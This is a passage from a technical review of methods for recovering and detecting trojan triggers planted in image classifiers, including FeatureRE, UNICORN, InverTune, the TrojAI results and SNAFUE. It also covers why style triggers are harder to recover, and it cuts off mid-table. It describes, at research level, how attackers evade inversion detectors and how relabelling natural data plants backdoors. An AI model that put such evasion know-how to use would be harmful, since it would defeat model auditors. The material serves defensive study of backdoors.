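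FeatureRE assumes that trigger activations work independently of the others, and an attacker can violate this assumption. When the researchers trained networks with an extra penalty that tied the two groups of activations together, detection accuracy fell to 65%. These networks were also less accurate on clean images, at 87.4% compared with 94.3% for networks with an ordinary patch trojan, and their trigger success rate was 93.7% instead of nearly 100%.

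### UNICORN: searching for the right description of an image

FeatureRE keeps the mask and pattern but moves them into the model's activations. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, moved them into a different description of the image. They write an image with a trigger as

x' = φ⁻¹((1 − m)φ(x) + mp)

where φ converts the photograph x into some other set of numbers and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ changes nothing, this is the formula from *Neural Cleanse*.

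A sepia filter shows why the conversion could help. In red, green and blue values, sepia changes a blue sky and a green lawn differently, so no fixed pattern describes it. If φ describes each pixel by one number for brightness and two for colour, the filter keeps the brightness and sets the two colour numbers to the same brownish values everywhere, which a single mask and pattern can do.

Because the description that suits the trigger isn't known in advance, UNICORN represents φ and its inverse with two neural networks and trains them together with the mask and pattern. Applying φ and then its inverse to a photograph must return nearly the original, the mask must be small in the new description, and the altered image must stay close to the photograph on a standard measure of structural similarity.

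Wang and colleagues point out that a search under these conditions could return a general transformation unrelated to the planted trojan, so they add a condition much like FeatureRE's. The model must still predict the target class when 10% of the activations come from an image with the reconstructed trigger and the other 90% come from a different, clean image.

The test covered eight attacks, including three Instagram filters (Moon, Kelvin and 1977), a small patch, a pattern blended into the whole image, and warping. On average, the reconstructed triggers made the models return the target class 95.6% of the time. This is the triggers' success rate, not detection accuracy, and it meets only the weakest standard of recovery, that the reconstruction causes the misclassification. The figure comes from models that contained trojans, so it doesn't show how often UNICORN would wrongly flag a clean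 model.

### InverTune: finding the target without matching the trigger

*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapted inversion to CLIP. A defender can search a ten-label classifier one label at a time, but CLIP accepts any phrase as a label, so the defender can't try them all.

InverTune begins by finding one small change that, added to any photograph, makes the model misclassify as many of them as possible, without aiming at a particular answer. It then picks the label whose share of the model's answers rises most:

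target = the label y with the largest P_changed(y) − P_clean(y)

If "mushroom" accounts for 1% of the answers on clean photographs and 40% on changed ones, the difference is 39 percentage points, and "mushroom" becomes the suspected class.

Sun and colleagues found that this works even though the search does not recover the trigger. They compared the changed photographs with photographs carrying the real trigger, in a model trojaned with BadCLIP. The two groups stayed far apart in the model's image features, but both had moved towards the text of the target class. They conclude that the trojan had created a general weakness in that direction, which an attack can exploit without imitating the trigger. An investigator could therefore identify the target class from an image that contains nothing resembling the trigger.

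Once InverTune has a target, it reconstructs a trigger, again using a pixel mask and pattern. Its loss rewards a match between the altered image and the target text, and penalises large masks, visible changes and large shifts in the image's embedding. InverTune then finds the neurons that respond most to the reconstructed trigger and retrains them to respond similarly with and without it.

Sun and colleagues score the result by how well it removes the trojan. BadCLIP's trigger success rate fell from 98.36% to 0.49%, and accuracy on clean images fell by 3.07%. Across six attacks in ImageNet classification, trigger success fell by an average of 89.88%. These repair results show that the reconstructions were good enough to locate the responsible neurons, but they don't measure how closely the reconstructions resembled the trigger.

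### Polygons and filters in the TrojAI rounds

TrojAI has the largest body of machine-scored tests. Its evaluators trained 19,264 models during the programme, about half with trojans, and kept some on closed servers so that teams couldn't tune their detectors to the answers.

In the early image rounds, the models classified synthetic traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. A trigger was either a coloured polygon on the sign or in the background, or an Instagram filter that changed the colour of the whole image, for example to sepia. Some polygons worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour, and a model could contain up to four triggers. The evaluators note that filters challenge many inversion methods' assumption that a trigger is a compact region.

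The best inversion methods did well in all five image rounds for which the report lists their results:

| Image round | Best AUC from trigger inversion | Team |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | Purdue |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | Purdue |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | Purdue |
| February 2021 | 0.93 | SRI |
| September 2022 | 0.86 | SRI |

Each score covers a whole round, so it can't show whether a detector did equally well on polygons and filters. A detector could score an AUC of 0.92 and still be weak on one kind of trigger if it rarely missed the other. The FeatureRE comparison is much smaller, but it remains the better evidence on this question.

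The methods' designs show which triggers their developers had in mind. SRI's TopoTrigger targets patches. It favours reconstructions with few separate pieces, for much the same reason that TABOR penalises scattered specks, and it produces several different candidates in case the first is wrong. A second program, trained on models with known trojans, then judges the candidates by their shape, colour and effect on the output. This program's accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in training models. TopoTrigger's preference for compact shapes can't help it find a style trigger such as a sepia tone. FeatureRE and UNICORN, which the Purdue and University of Massachusetts team contributed, are the methods in the report that handle both patch and style triggers.

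False alarms were a persistent problem because even a clean model confuses some classes, and a search for a way to turn one class into another will often find one. The Purdue team's Ex-Ray checks for this. If a reconstructed trigger turns stop signs into yield signs, Ex-Ray compares the neurons that distinguish the two signs in ordinary photographs with those that distinguish a plain stop sign from one with the trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as merely adding features of a yield sign and dismisses it as natural. This check raised the accuracy of detectors based on ABS by 17% to 41%, and FeatureRE also uses it.

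That filter suits a buyer checking whether someone has tampered with a model, but it is less suitable for a developer, because some of the patterns it discards may be flaws the model learned by itself.

Reese and colleagues report that inversion worked acceptably in more than half of the programme's rounds, which also covered text, object detection and other tasks. They note that inversion needs careful tuning as well as heavy computation, and that it assumes the trigger is consistent and small in the model's features. They add that it can work poorly when several triggers share a target class or when a trigger is indistinguishable from ordinary data.

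The report also contains a theoretical analysis, by the Indiana team, of what makes a trojan detectable. It treats the honest task and the trojaned task as two probability distributions over images and labels, and argues that the distance d between them determines how easy detection is. Under a condition that the team expects to hold in most cases,

d ≤ βPr(B) / Z

Pr(B) is the share of ordinary images that the trigger would send to the target class. β compares how often triggered images occur in the trojaned task with how often their untriggered originals occur in the honest one, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If β is 1 and triggered images are very rare in ordinary data, the limit on d is about 0.5 for a trigger that works on every image, and about 0.001 for one that works only on piggy banks, assuming piggy banks make up one image in 1,000.

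The bound doesn't depend on how the trigger looks, so a universal style could in principle be as detectable as a universal patch. It also suggests that class-universal triggers of any kind are harder to detect than universal ones. But the bound describes an idealised trojan, and a large distance doesn't guarantee that a particular search will find the difference.

### Everyday objects as triggers

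None of the detection tests above used natural-object triggers. Emily Wenger and colleagues studied these triggers in face recognition, using objects such as sunglasses and earrings that people wore in the photographs. In 2021 they reported that four defences designed for digitally added triggers, including *Neural Cleanse*, were ineffective against these objects. They attributed this to physical objects violating the defences' assumptions.

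Inversion with a mask may do poorly on natural-object triggers because the mask and pattern stay the same in every photograph, while earrings, for example, move with the head, change in apparent size and catch the light differently. This fits the 2023 surveys, in which TABOR did far worse on natural objects than RFLA, which tries its patches in many positions.

Staging photographs with real objects is slow, so in 2022 Wenger and colleagues turned to searching existing collections, including ImageNet, for objects that already appear alongside many others. They called such collections natural backdoor datasets. Relabelling the photographs that contain one of these objects yields a trojan without any new pictures, and Casper and colleagues later did much the same with forks.

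FeatureRE and UNICORN might handle moving objects better because they don't require the same pixels to change every time. But both methods also assume that the trigger's activations determine the output regardless of the rest of the image, and a trojan like the fork would fit that assumption poorly. The fork produced "cicada" in less than a third of the images that contained one, so other features evidently still affected the output. FeatureRE, with its threshold of 80%, could easily miss it. Forks are also a good example of a trigger that resembles ordinary data, because they are common in food photographs.

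### Photo filters are not style transfer

Security papers often describe filters as style triggers. The FeatureRE paper says earlier methods handle image style transformations poorly, and the TrojAI report uses Instagram filters as its example of a style-based trigger. The 2023 experiment used different styles, which were probably much harder to reconstruct.

A colour filter applies roughly the same rule to every pixel. A simple one computes each pixel's new red, green and blue values from its old ones, using about a dozen numbers for the entire image. It leaves edges and textures where they were, so a sepia piggy bank still has the surface of a piggy bank. Style transfer changes the surface. To give a piggy bank the look of jellybeans, it has to add small rounded shapes and fit them to the object's outlines, which is impossible with a rule applied to each pixel separately.

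The limits that make the FeatureRE and UNICORN searches manageable may also exclude style triggers. FeatureRE penalises an altered photograph when its mean squared difference from the original exceeds 0.15 on normalised pixel values. On CIFAR-10, that is a typical change of about 20 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. UNICORN requires structural similarity to the original, which a new texture tends to reduce. Both limits make sense against an attacker who wants the trigger to go unnoticed, but Casper and colleagues chose the elephant-skin and jellybean textures because people would notice them.

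Neither study included this kind of style transfer, so their results don't establish that anyone could detect the elephant-skin trojan, but they do make it plausible. A photo filter, which covers the whole image and varies with the photograph, left a consistent trace in the model's activations, and FeatureRE found it in 18 of the 20 networks with that trigger. Elephant skin made the model classify 100% of test images as "ice cream", so it too must affect the model in some way that overrides the rest of the photograph. A search through the activations might identify "ice cream" as a target class even though hardly any judges in the combined 2023 survey could pick out the elephant skin.

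## Why style triggers are harder to recover

No method led most judges to identify any of the four styles, although those triggers worked nearly every time. Casper and colleagues suggest in their competition report that current techniques may be poor at interpreting stylistic triggers, or that crowdworkers may be unable to make sense of them. A technique could fail because it cannot produce the style at all, or because it can but settles on something else, such as ordinary features of the target class. No published experiment separates these possibilities, but existing results narrow them down.

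### Trojan strength and uneven comparisons

Weak trojans do not explain why style triggers are harder to recover. The mean trigger success rate was 94.8% for patches, 94.0% for styles and 37.4% for natural objects, yet judges recognised natural-object triggers almost three times as often as style triggers.

These success rates measure the response to fully repainted photographs, but a search starts from noise and passes through faint, partial versions of its final image. A style trojan could work well at full strength and still do little to guide the search at the start. Measuring the target class's probability at 10%, 25% and 50% of the full style, and for patches faded to the same levels, would show whether this happens.

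The three kinds of trigger also differed in ways unrelated to appearance. The recognition rates below are averages over the nine single methods in Casper and colleagues' 2023 experiment.

| | Patches | Styles | Natural objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers tested | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Universal triggers | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Poisoned images per trojan | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Answer options | Pictures | Pictures | Words |
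| Recognition rate, all triggers | 33% | 14% | 40% |
| Recognition rate, universal triggers only | 43% | 16% | 40% |

Patches and styles match in the first four rows, so those factors can't explain the gap between them. Natural objects had three possible advantages over styles: they were all universal, they had twice as many poisoned images, and judges chose among words rather than pictures. Leaving out the class-universal triggers removes the first advantage and hardly changes the result for styles. The effect of using words is unknown. A survey could measure it by offering "jaguar" and "wood" as written options, or by offering pictures of forks and apples.

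Four triggers of each kind is a small sample, but the four styles come last of the twelve triggers whether ranked by best single method, by average over the nine methods or by the combined survey. If the kind of trigger made no difference, the four styles would take the bottom four places in a ranking only one time in 495. The kind of trigger therefore very probably matters, at least in this network.

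It's less clear which property of a style makes it harder to recover. The patches and natural objects were all compact and had an outline, while each style was both a texture and covered the whole image. No trigger in the experiment had only one of these two properties, so the results can't separate their effects.

### What a mask and pattern can't express

A patch is one fixed pattern, but a style changes every photograph differently, so the same pixel position can change differently in two photographs. Wang and colleagues gave this as the reason older inversion methods failed on what they called feature-space triggers.

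Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.2 in one photograph and 0.8 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. A filter that raises contrast computes

x' = 1.5x − 0.25

and turns the two values into 0.05 and 0.95. The gap between them grows from 0.6 to 0.9.

A mask m and a constant pattern p instead give

x' = (1 − m)x + mp

The term mp adds the same amount to both pixels, so the gap between them becomes 0.6(1 − m). With m between 0 and 1, the gap cannot grow. The best fit by squared error is m = 0, which leaves both pixels unchanged, each 0.15 away from its filtered value. An exact match would need m = −0.5 and p = 0.5, but the methods don't allow a negative mask.

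A mask and pattern can reproduce a filter that lowers contrast. For example, x' = 0.5x + 0.25 changes pixel values of 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.35 and 0.65, and a mask of 0.5 with a pattern of 0.5 gives exactly the same result. A mask and pattern can therefore reproduce even a trigger that covers the whole image, provided that it only blends the image with a fixed picture.

Style transfer is further out of reach than any contrast filter. Casper and colleagues used a method that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge introduced, which measures style with a separate image network. For each pair of feature channels i and j in that network, it computes

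G_ij = sum over positions k of F_ik × F_jk

where F_ik is the activation of channel i at position k. These sums record which features occur together but not where they occur. An optimiser then alters the photograph until its sums are close to those of the jellybean picture, while a second term in the loss keeps the piggy bank recognisable.

The positions of the beans therefore depend on the shape of the piggy bank. Two photographs might have the same brightness, 0.2, at one position before the style is applied. Afterwards, that position might have a brightness of 0.7 in one photograph, where it falls on a bean's highlight, and 0.1 in the other, where it falls in the gap between two beans. No rule that uses only the pixel's old value can produce both results, whatever the mask's values.

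If this were the whole explanation, methods with more freedom should recover styles. Security tests partly support this. FeatureRE, which replaces the fixed pattern with a network that alters each photograph separately, detected 18 of 20 models whose trigger was a photo filter, while K-Arm detected none. However, FeatureRE also moved its main restriction from the pixels to the model's internal features, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from being able to express a filter. Wang and colleagues also mention DFST, an attack that repaints photographs in another style with an image-to-image network, but they did not test it.

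The survey results suggest that limits on what a method can draw don't fully explain why styles are harder to recover. Feature visualisation draws the entire image, so it could fill it with a texture. The Fourier versions failed on every kind of trigger, so they can't show why styles are harder. The CPPN version that targeted the class output had recognition rates of 62% for patches and 45% for natural objects, but only 6% for styles. Even on the two universal styles, which need no source object, it scored only 21% (jaguar) and 0% (elephant skin). CPPNs have trouble with fine texture, but a jaguar's spots are fairly coarse, so this probably doesn't fully explain the low jaguar score.

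Researchers could test expressibility directly by building style transfer into the search. The program would apply the style of a reference picture to ordinary photographs and adjust that picture until the network returned the target class. This search could produce all four styles, and judges could look at the reference picture itself. If they recognised it as often as they recognise patches, the earlier methods' limited expressiveness was the main obstacle.

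Patch-based methods can show a style only as a patch of texture. An even simpler test for these methods is to paste a square of real elephant skin into photographs and count how often the network classifies them as "ice cream". If it almost never does, the methods had no chance of finding the texture, because their objective would not have rewarded it.

### Ordinary features of the target class

The "ice cream" output responds to ice cream as well as to the elephant-skin trigger, so feature synthesis can increase it by generating images of either. Tagade and Rumbelow saw this in the competition, where the strong natural features of a class tended to hide its trojan.

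The same thing happens with real photographs. In one test on an ordinary network, Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE to find patches that would make the network label hippopotamuses as Indian elephants. SNAFUE returned pictures of African elephants, which the filter against images of the target class had not removed.

Another experiment consisted of 5,000 attacks between pairs of similar classes. Of the patches SNAFUE selected, 6.9% fooled the network at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from the middle of target-class photographs and screened at the same ratio. In that setting, pictures of the target class worked better than the unexpected features SNAFUE is meant to find.

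But this kind of competition affects every trojan. The researchers chose the target classes at random, so there is no reason to expect ice cream to compete more strongly than bullfrogs. Competition could explain the gap only if styles competed less strongly than patches.

That could happen if the search builds its picture piece by piece. A smiley covering 8% of the image is a complete trigger, whereas elephant skin covering the same area is only part of a trigger that the network learned from whole images. Suppose the smiley raises the output for its target class, "bullfrog", by 10, while a fragment of elephant skin raises the output for its target class, "ice cream", by 1. If a small piece of the real target class adds 3 in both cases, the search would draw a smiley for "bullfrog" but ice cream for "ice cream". These numbers are invented, and the measurements of partial styles described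 above would show whether they are realistic.

Several methods, including RFLA, FEUD and RFLA-Gen2, penalise resemblance to the target class. If competition from that class were the only obstacle, the penalty should help with styles, but RFLA scored 12% on them and FEUD 12.5%. This test is confounded, because both methods search for a patch and so also have difficulty expressing a style. The penalty is also imperfect, since FEUD still produced a dog in the grass for the target "vizsla".

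TextCAVs avoids more of these problems. It constructs no image, so no mask or patch limits it, and it subtracts a clean network's sensitivities, which should cancel most ordinary features of the target class. The organisers still described style trojans as elusive after seeing all four featured entries, including TextCAVs. This suggests another obstacle, at least for methods based on words. The word "jaguar" probably translates into activations for the whole animal, while the trojan responds to a jaguar's coat painted over a bus or a teapot, and the classifier may represent the two quite differently.

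Researchers could remove the competition by adding labels that no ordinary photograph has and linking each of the same twelve triggers to its own new label. Nothing else in the training data would then raise that label's output, so a search would not produce ice cream instead of the trigger. If feature visualisation began to show elephant skin and jellybeans, competition was the main reason the styles were hard to recover. If patches and objects improved but the styles still failed, the main reason was something else.

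A less drastic version keeps the existing network and maximises the difference between its target output and that of a clean copy:

f_trojaned(x)_y − f_clean(x)_y

where y is the target class. Anything that raises both outputs equally adds nothing to this score.

### Whether people recognise a texture

Judges may have missed the right style in some synthesised pictures, because people usually describe a picture by the things in it. A judge who sees a wrinkled grey texture on something shaped like a bowl might pick the answer closest to the bowl's shape or colour. Patches and natural objects have their own outlines, so judges should miss them less often.

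There is little evidence either way. Casper and colleagues chose triggers that the public would easily recognise, but a close-up of jellybeans is easier to identify than a piggy bank repainted to look like them.

SNAFUE had found sets of photographs that fooled an ordinary network. In a small test, the same researchers tried to identify what each set had in common by having BLIP caption each photograph and ChatGPT 3.5 summarise the captions. This worked for sets that showed cats or children. For a set of striped and barred objects that the network confused with spatulas, ChatGPT found no common theme, although the researchers could see that the photographs shared parallel lines. This suggests that a shared pattern was harder for these programs to name than a shared object, but the evidence on patterns comes from a single set of images, and both programs date from 2022.

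The near-chance average survey score for styles could mean that the pictures are meaningless or that judges overlook the textures in them. Judges choose by colour or shape in both cases, so the scores can't distinguish between the two.

The 2023 surveys had no control group for any kind of trigger, but one would be easy to add. Researchers could show 100 new judges ten photographs actually repainted in elephant skin, with the same eight options as before. The share who chose elephant skin would be the highest score the synthesis methods could be expected to reach. If 90% did, recognition would not be the obstacle, but if only 20% did, even a perfect reconstruction would have looked like a failure, and the survey would be the wrong test for styles.

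Researchers could also measure texture in the existing synthesised pictures without judges, by computing the sums G_ij for each picture and finding which of the eight options has the most similar sums. If the true style was the closest match much more often than one time in eight, that would mean the methods had captured the texture and the judges had missed it.

### Other inputs that activate the trojan

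An input can activate a trojan without resembling the inserted trigger. *Neural Cleanse* produced examples in 2019. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) argues that inserting a trojan inevitably creates such alternative triggers. A network compresses many possible images into a much smaller set of internal features, so many different changes to the pixels can produce the same change in those features.

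To look for alternatives, they first compute a backdoor direction

d = (μ_triggered − μ_clean) / ‖μ_triggered − μ_clean‖

where each μ is the average of the features just before the final layer, over images with or without the trigger. They then alter a photograph x to maximise

J(x) = −L(f(x), y) + β × (φ(x) · d)

Here L is the usual loss for the target class y, φ(x) is the photograph's feature vector, and β sets how strongly the search follows the backdoor direction. In the main tests, each pixel value could change by at most 32 on a scale of 0 to 255.

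One network had learned to respond to a 3-by-3-pixel white square in the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs. The square produced the target class 97.3% of the time, and the alternative triggers produced it 99.8% of the time. Across 24 combinations of dataset, network and trigger, the alternatives succeeded between 63% and 100% of the time.

Alternative triggers also still worked after attempts at repair. Abad and colleagues applied two existing repair methods, BAN and NAD, to networks with four kinds of trigger. BAN cut the original triggers' success rate to 9–21%, but newly optimised alternatives still succeeded 74–87% of the time. After NAD, the rates were 8–10% for the original triggers and 63–85% for the alternatives.

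For someone trying to recover a trigger, this means that a search can achieve an excellent loss and still return the wrong feature.

It's unclear how many of these alternatives use the trojan, because small, well-chosen changes can also make a clean network assign a photograph to a chosen class. Abad and colleagues found that the original triggers worked no better than chance on clean networks, but they report no targeted search on those networks. They recognise that a search could get a cat classified as a dog through the features the network normally uses to recognise dogs, and they rely on the direction d to exclude this. But d comes from the last features before the output, and by their analysis it mainly raises the target class's score, so almost any image that the network assigns to that class might line up with d. Running the same search on clean networks would show how much of the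 success depends on the trojan.

Abad and colleagues also optimise each alternative for a single photograph and leave universal alternatives to future work. The 2023 experiment instead used methods for finding features that work on many photographs.

The white square has alternatives too, so even if every alternative does use the trojan, their existence doesn't explain why styles do worse than patches. Styles would need more alternatives, or ones that are easier to find. One way to check is to compare the search's loss for the true trigger with its loss for the pictures it returned. If real elephant skin has a lower loss than anything the method found, the search failed to reach it, or the method couldn't express it. If the returned pictures have a lower loss, the objective favours something other than the trigger, and a more powerful optimiser would make no difference.

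### How transformers represent different triggers

Some trojans seem more open to alternative triggers than others. The evidence comes from *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, a 2026 study of a newer kind of image network than the ResNet50 in the surveys. A vision transformer cuts an image into squares and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. An additional summary token collects information from all the squares across the network's layers (12 in this study), and the network bases its answer on that token.

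The researchers computed a trigger direction for each layer by subtracting the activations of clean images from those of the same images with the trigger, then averaging the differences. Across 33 networks, adding the direction to every token caused 94% of clean images to be classified as the target class. Removing it from the weights cut the average trigger success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. So a single direction accounted for most of the trojan's effect, whether the trigger was a patch or a subtle change to the whole image.

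For a fixed patch, or a fixed picture of Hello Kitty laid faintly over the whole image, this direction was present across the image's tokens from the earliest layers but reached the summary token late. It reached the summary token earlier for three subtler triggers: WaNet, which warps the image slightly; BPP, which reduces its range of colours; and SSBA, which adds a different faint pattern to each image. The researchers' explanation is that the network can detect a slight disturbance in each square separately, but needs a different detector for each position in the Hello Kitty picture because each square contains a different piece of it.

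They then made small changes to 3,200 clean images to cause errors, without targeting a particular class, and checked whether the changes followed the trigger direction. The table shows the average cosine similarity in the seventh layer for networks trained on CIFAR-100 with 10% of images poisoned.

| Trigger | Images that ended in the target class | Images that ended in other classes |
|---|---|---|
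| Patch | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| WaNet (warping) | 0.72 | −0.18 |
| BPP (fewer colours) | 0.84 | 0.21 |

For warping and colour reduction, the altered images that reached the target class apparently did so through the trojan, although nobody had warped them or reduced their colours. For the patch, the trojan seems not to have contributed at this layer. These results are stronger evidence than the alignment that Abad and colleagues report, because the search did not reward alignment and the comparison covers a middle layer and includes images that ended up in other classes. However, each pixel value could change by at most 8 out of 255, which is too little to produce a visible patch.

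A style might behave like warping in this respect. Jellybean texture is easy to see, but it repeats across the image, so a network could detect it in each square separately. Many scattered changes might then activate the trojan without looking like jellybeans, and a search would have more ways to miss the style than to miss a smiley. This would explain the gap between styles and patches, but it is conjecture because none of the triggers in the study used style transfer. Covering the whole image isn't enough to produce the effect, since the Hello Kitty picture did that and behaved much like a patch.

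Results from the older type of network give no clear support. When Wang and colleagues applied FeatureRE at the ninth convolutional layer of a ResNet18, it classified 88% of models correctly for both patches and photo filters. At the last convolutional layer, it classified 98% correctly for patches and 93% for filters, a difference of two models out of 40. Filter trojans were about as easy to detect as patch trojans at both layers, but a photo filter is a much simpler change than a style.

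The transformer study also includes a detector that needs only the network's weights. It measures how strongly the early layers' weights line up with each class's output and flags a class that stands out. It worked well for WaNet and BPP, gave borderline results for SSBA and failed for patches. If it also flagged the target class in networks with style trojans, that would suggest networks represent styles more like warping than like patches.

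A set of four triggers could separate the effects of texture and area. Researchers would train otherwise identical networks on a smiley patch, a smiley laid faintly over the whole photograph, a small square of jellybean texture and full jellybean style transfer, then run the same searches on each and survey the same number of judges. If both jellybean triggers were hard to recover, texture would be the likely cause, and if both whole-image triggers were, area would be. If only style transfer was hard to recover, the likely cause would be the way it adapts to each photograph, although the combination of texture and area might also matter. Repeating the test with several pictures and textures would guard against another result that depends on four particular triggers.

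## Evidence from ordinary models and from other tests of feature visualisation

The surveys, the competition and the detection tests all used faults that researchers had inserted. A developer usually wants to find faults that a model picked up in training without anyone intending it, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability tools have rarely found previously unknown bugs. The same group also ran SNAFUE on an ordinary network, and other researchers have tested feature visualisation on tasks that don't involve recovering a trigger. These studies give some evidence on whether success with inserted triggers carries over to faults that nobody inserted.

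### SNAFUE on an ordinary network

In 2022, Casper and colleagues applied SNAFUE to a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet to look for copy/paste attacks, in which pasting one real photograph into another produces a chosen wrong label. Each pasted photograph was 100 by 100 pixels and covered about 15% of the 256 by 256 image.

They scored a patch by the share of photographs that the network assigned to the target class with the patch, minus the share it assigned to that class without the patch. Suppose the network labels 4 of 50 envelopes as cartons without the patch and 29 with it. The patch's success rate is then 25 out of 50, or 50%. The subtraction matters for similar classes, which the network sometimes confuses even without a patch.

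The researchers first tried to reproduce the nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet networks that they knew of, three from each of three papers. All nine had relied on people to interpret images and test ideas by hand. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine without human help, and most showed features similar to those people had identified. These attacks are the closest thing to known answers for an ordinary network. However, SNAFUE received the source and target classes, and the list contained only faults that someone had already found, some with closely related methods. Three of the nine attacks also needed to work on only one photograph each.

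A broader search covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, the researchers ran one attack towards each of the five classes that the network confused it with most, for a total of 5,000 attacks and 50,000 natural patches. Many of the results are easy to describe. Pictures of cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, and pictures of young children made it label tandem bicycles as tricycles. Casper and colleagues attribute both to biases in the training data. They attribute other results to the way the network represents images. For example, black and white birds raised the "killer whale" output, and red or orange cars raised the "fiddler crab" output.

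Of the 50,000 patches, 3,451 (6.9%) succeeded at least half the time. The best patch did so in 963 of the 5,000 attacks (19%). Casper and colleagues report that in all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one patch fooled the network on at least one photograph. This is easy to achieve, because each attack had ten patches and 50 photographs, and the two classes were already hard for the network to distinguish.

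The claim that SNAFUE found hundreds of easily described weaknesses rests on the researchers' own reading of the pictures rather than a survey. Some sets of pictures were too varied to suggest any explanation, including one that made the network label damselflies as dragonflies. Nobody has a full list of the network's faults, so we can't tell what share of them the search found.

### What the control patches imply

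SNAFUE's patches succeeded 6.9% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the control patches, which came from photographs of the target class. An envelope with part of a carton pasted over it contains both objects, so "carton" is a defensible label. The control therefore measures how often a patch changes the label without revealing a fault. Because the control patches succeeded more often than SNAFUE's, a high success rate doesn't by itself show that a patch has exposed a strange association. Someone has to look at the patch and judge whether it should produce that label. A cat pasted on an envelope clearly shouldn't produce the label "carton", but it is much less interesting that African elephants pasted on hippopotamuses produced the label "Indian elephant".

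The control doesn't show that SNAFUE failed. SNAFUE filters out images that the network associates with the target class, while every control patch showed that class. SNAFUE's patches still succeeded about two thirds as often as the control patches. This suggests that a picture of something else can sometimes push the network towards a class nearly as effectively as a picture of the class itself.

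A different control would show how much the synthetic patches contribute to the search. Researchers could draw 300 photographs at random from those that pass the filter, keep the ten that work best, and score them in the same way. Some of those ten would be effective patches even though the 300 were random, so part of the 6.9% may come from the screening alone. The screening and the final scoring also seem to use the same 50 photographs per class, which would slightly inflate the figures for both SNAFUE and the existing control.

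### Attacks between unrelated classes

The inserted trojans linked triggers to target classes drawn at random. For example, one trojan linked a strawberry on a red wolf to the class "goose". To see whether SNAFUE could find links between unrelated classes in the ordinary network, Casper and colleagues paired ten kinds of clothing, including aprons and jerseys, with ten traffic classes, including fire engines and street signs. They chose clothing because it usually appears with people, and a car's vision system that fails to recognise a pedestrian is dangerous.

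Only one of the 1,000 natural patches succeeded at least half the time. The synthetic patches that guided the search usually did, so the network could be pushed towards these labels, but natural photographs did not do this reliably. About 54% of the natural patches worked on at least one clothing photograph, and 87 of the 100 class pairs had such a patch. Casper and colleagues say the poor result could reflect a limitation of SNAFUE or of copy/paste attacks in general. If the limitation lies in copy/paste attacks, there may be few everyday objects that reliably make the network label an apron as a fire engine, so a better search would not find many.

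Recovering an inserted trigger that has no connection to its target class may be easier than recognising a natural fault that is only slightly unreasonable. When a smiley makes a model predict "bullfrog", anyone who sees the smiley knows that something is wrong. The natural faults that SNAFUE found mostly connected classes that already had something in common, so the evidence for them looks more like a legitimate feature. A method that penalises any resemblance to the target class could also suppress part of that evidence.

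### Natural trojans

The TrojAI programme also examined natural trojans, the shortcuts that a model learns without an attacker. Reese and colleagues report that the programme's evaluators looked for natural vulnerabilities in image models and probed them with patch attacks. Reese and colleagues conclude that an attacker could exploit such a shortcut just like a planted trigger, which makes it harder to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one. They add that some methods developed for trojans can help find and fix safety flaws.

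Some of the false alarms in the detection tests may therefore be useful to a developer, if the pattern makes sense to a person and occurs in pictures the model will encounter. Detection accuracy doesn't establish either condition, so neither a low score nor a high one shows whether the results are useful.

One of the programme's examples, a model that associates cows with grassy backgrounds, also shows that natural shortcuts needn't be compact. Grass can fill most of a photograph and has no outline, so it is more like a style trigger than a smiley. If synthesis methods generally perform poorly on textures that cover a large area, they could miss this kind of shortcut too.

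### Predicting what activates part of a network

If a visualisation shows what a network responds to, people who have seen it should be able to predict the network's response to a new photograph. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They studied feature maps in Inception V1, a convolutional neural network (CNN) trained on ImageNet. Each feature map is a set of neurons that respond to the same feature at different positions in an image.

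In the main experiment, ten people saw images that activated a feature map strongly and others that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The example images were either real photographs from ImageNet or synthetic images made with the method that Olah and colleagues introduced in 2017.

People chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with real ones. Without examples they scored close to 50%, the level expected from guessing. With real images they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster on average. In a second experiment with the same setup, 23 people scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with real ones. With only one strongly activating example, the scores were about 65% and 73%, respectively. Experts did no better than other participants, and feature maps that researchers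 had picked for clarity gave similar results to random ones.

The synthetic images clearly contained useful information, but example photographs, a simpler alternative, contained more. Borowski and colleagues discuss the objection that example photographs had an advantage because the new pictures were also photographs. They reply that the comparison is appropriate because an explanation is meant to show how a network handles natural images. The participants' scores are probably close to the best that people could achieve with these images, because one of the two new photographs activated the feature map very strongly and the other very weakly.

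This result applies directly to faults that appear in the available data, such as the fork trojan, but less so to a smiley that appears in none of the developer's photographs. In that case, the real images that most strongly activate "bullfrog" would be pictures of frogs, which would not reveal the trigger. Feature synthesis could have an advantage here, but the experiment did not include this situation. Casper and colleagues cite Borowski's team when they explain why SNAFUE shows people real photographs.

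Supporters of feature visualisation have also claimed that it can distinguish between features that always appear together in real photographs. For example, photographs might not show whether a neuron responds to dog faces or only to dog eyes, but a synthetic image might show the eyes alone. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim with 323 online participants. They took a photograph that strongly activated part of Inception V1 and made two copies, each with a 90 by 90 pixel square covered. They placed the square to reduce the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that produced the stronger activation.

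Different groups of 50 people saw different examples beforehand:

| Examples shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 67–68% |
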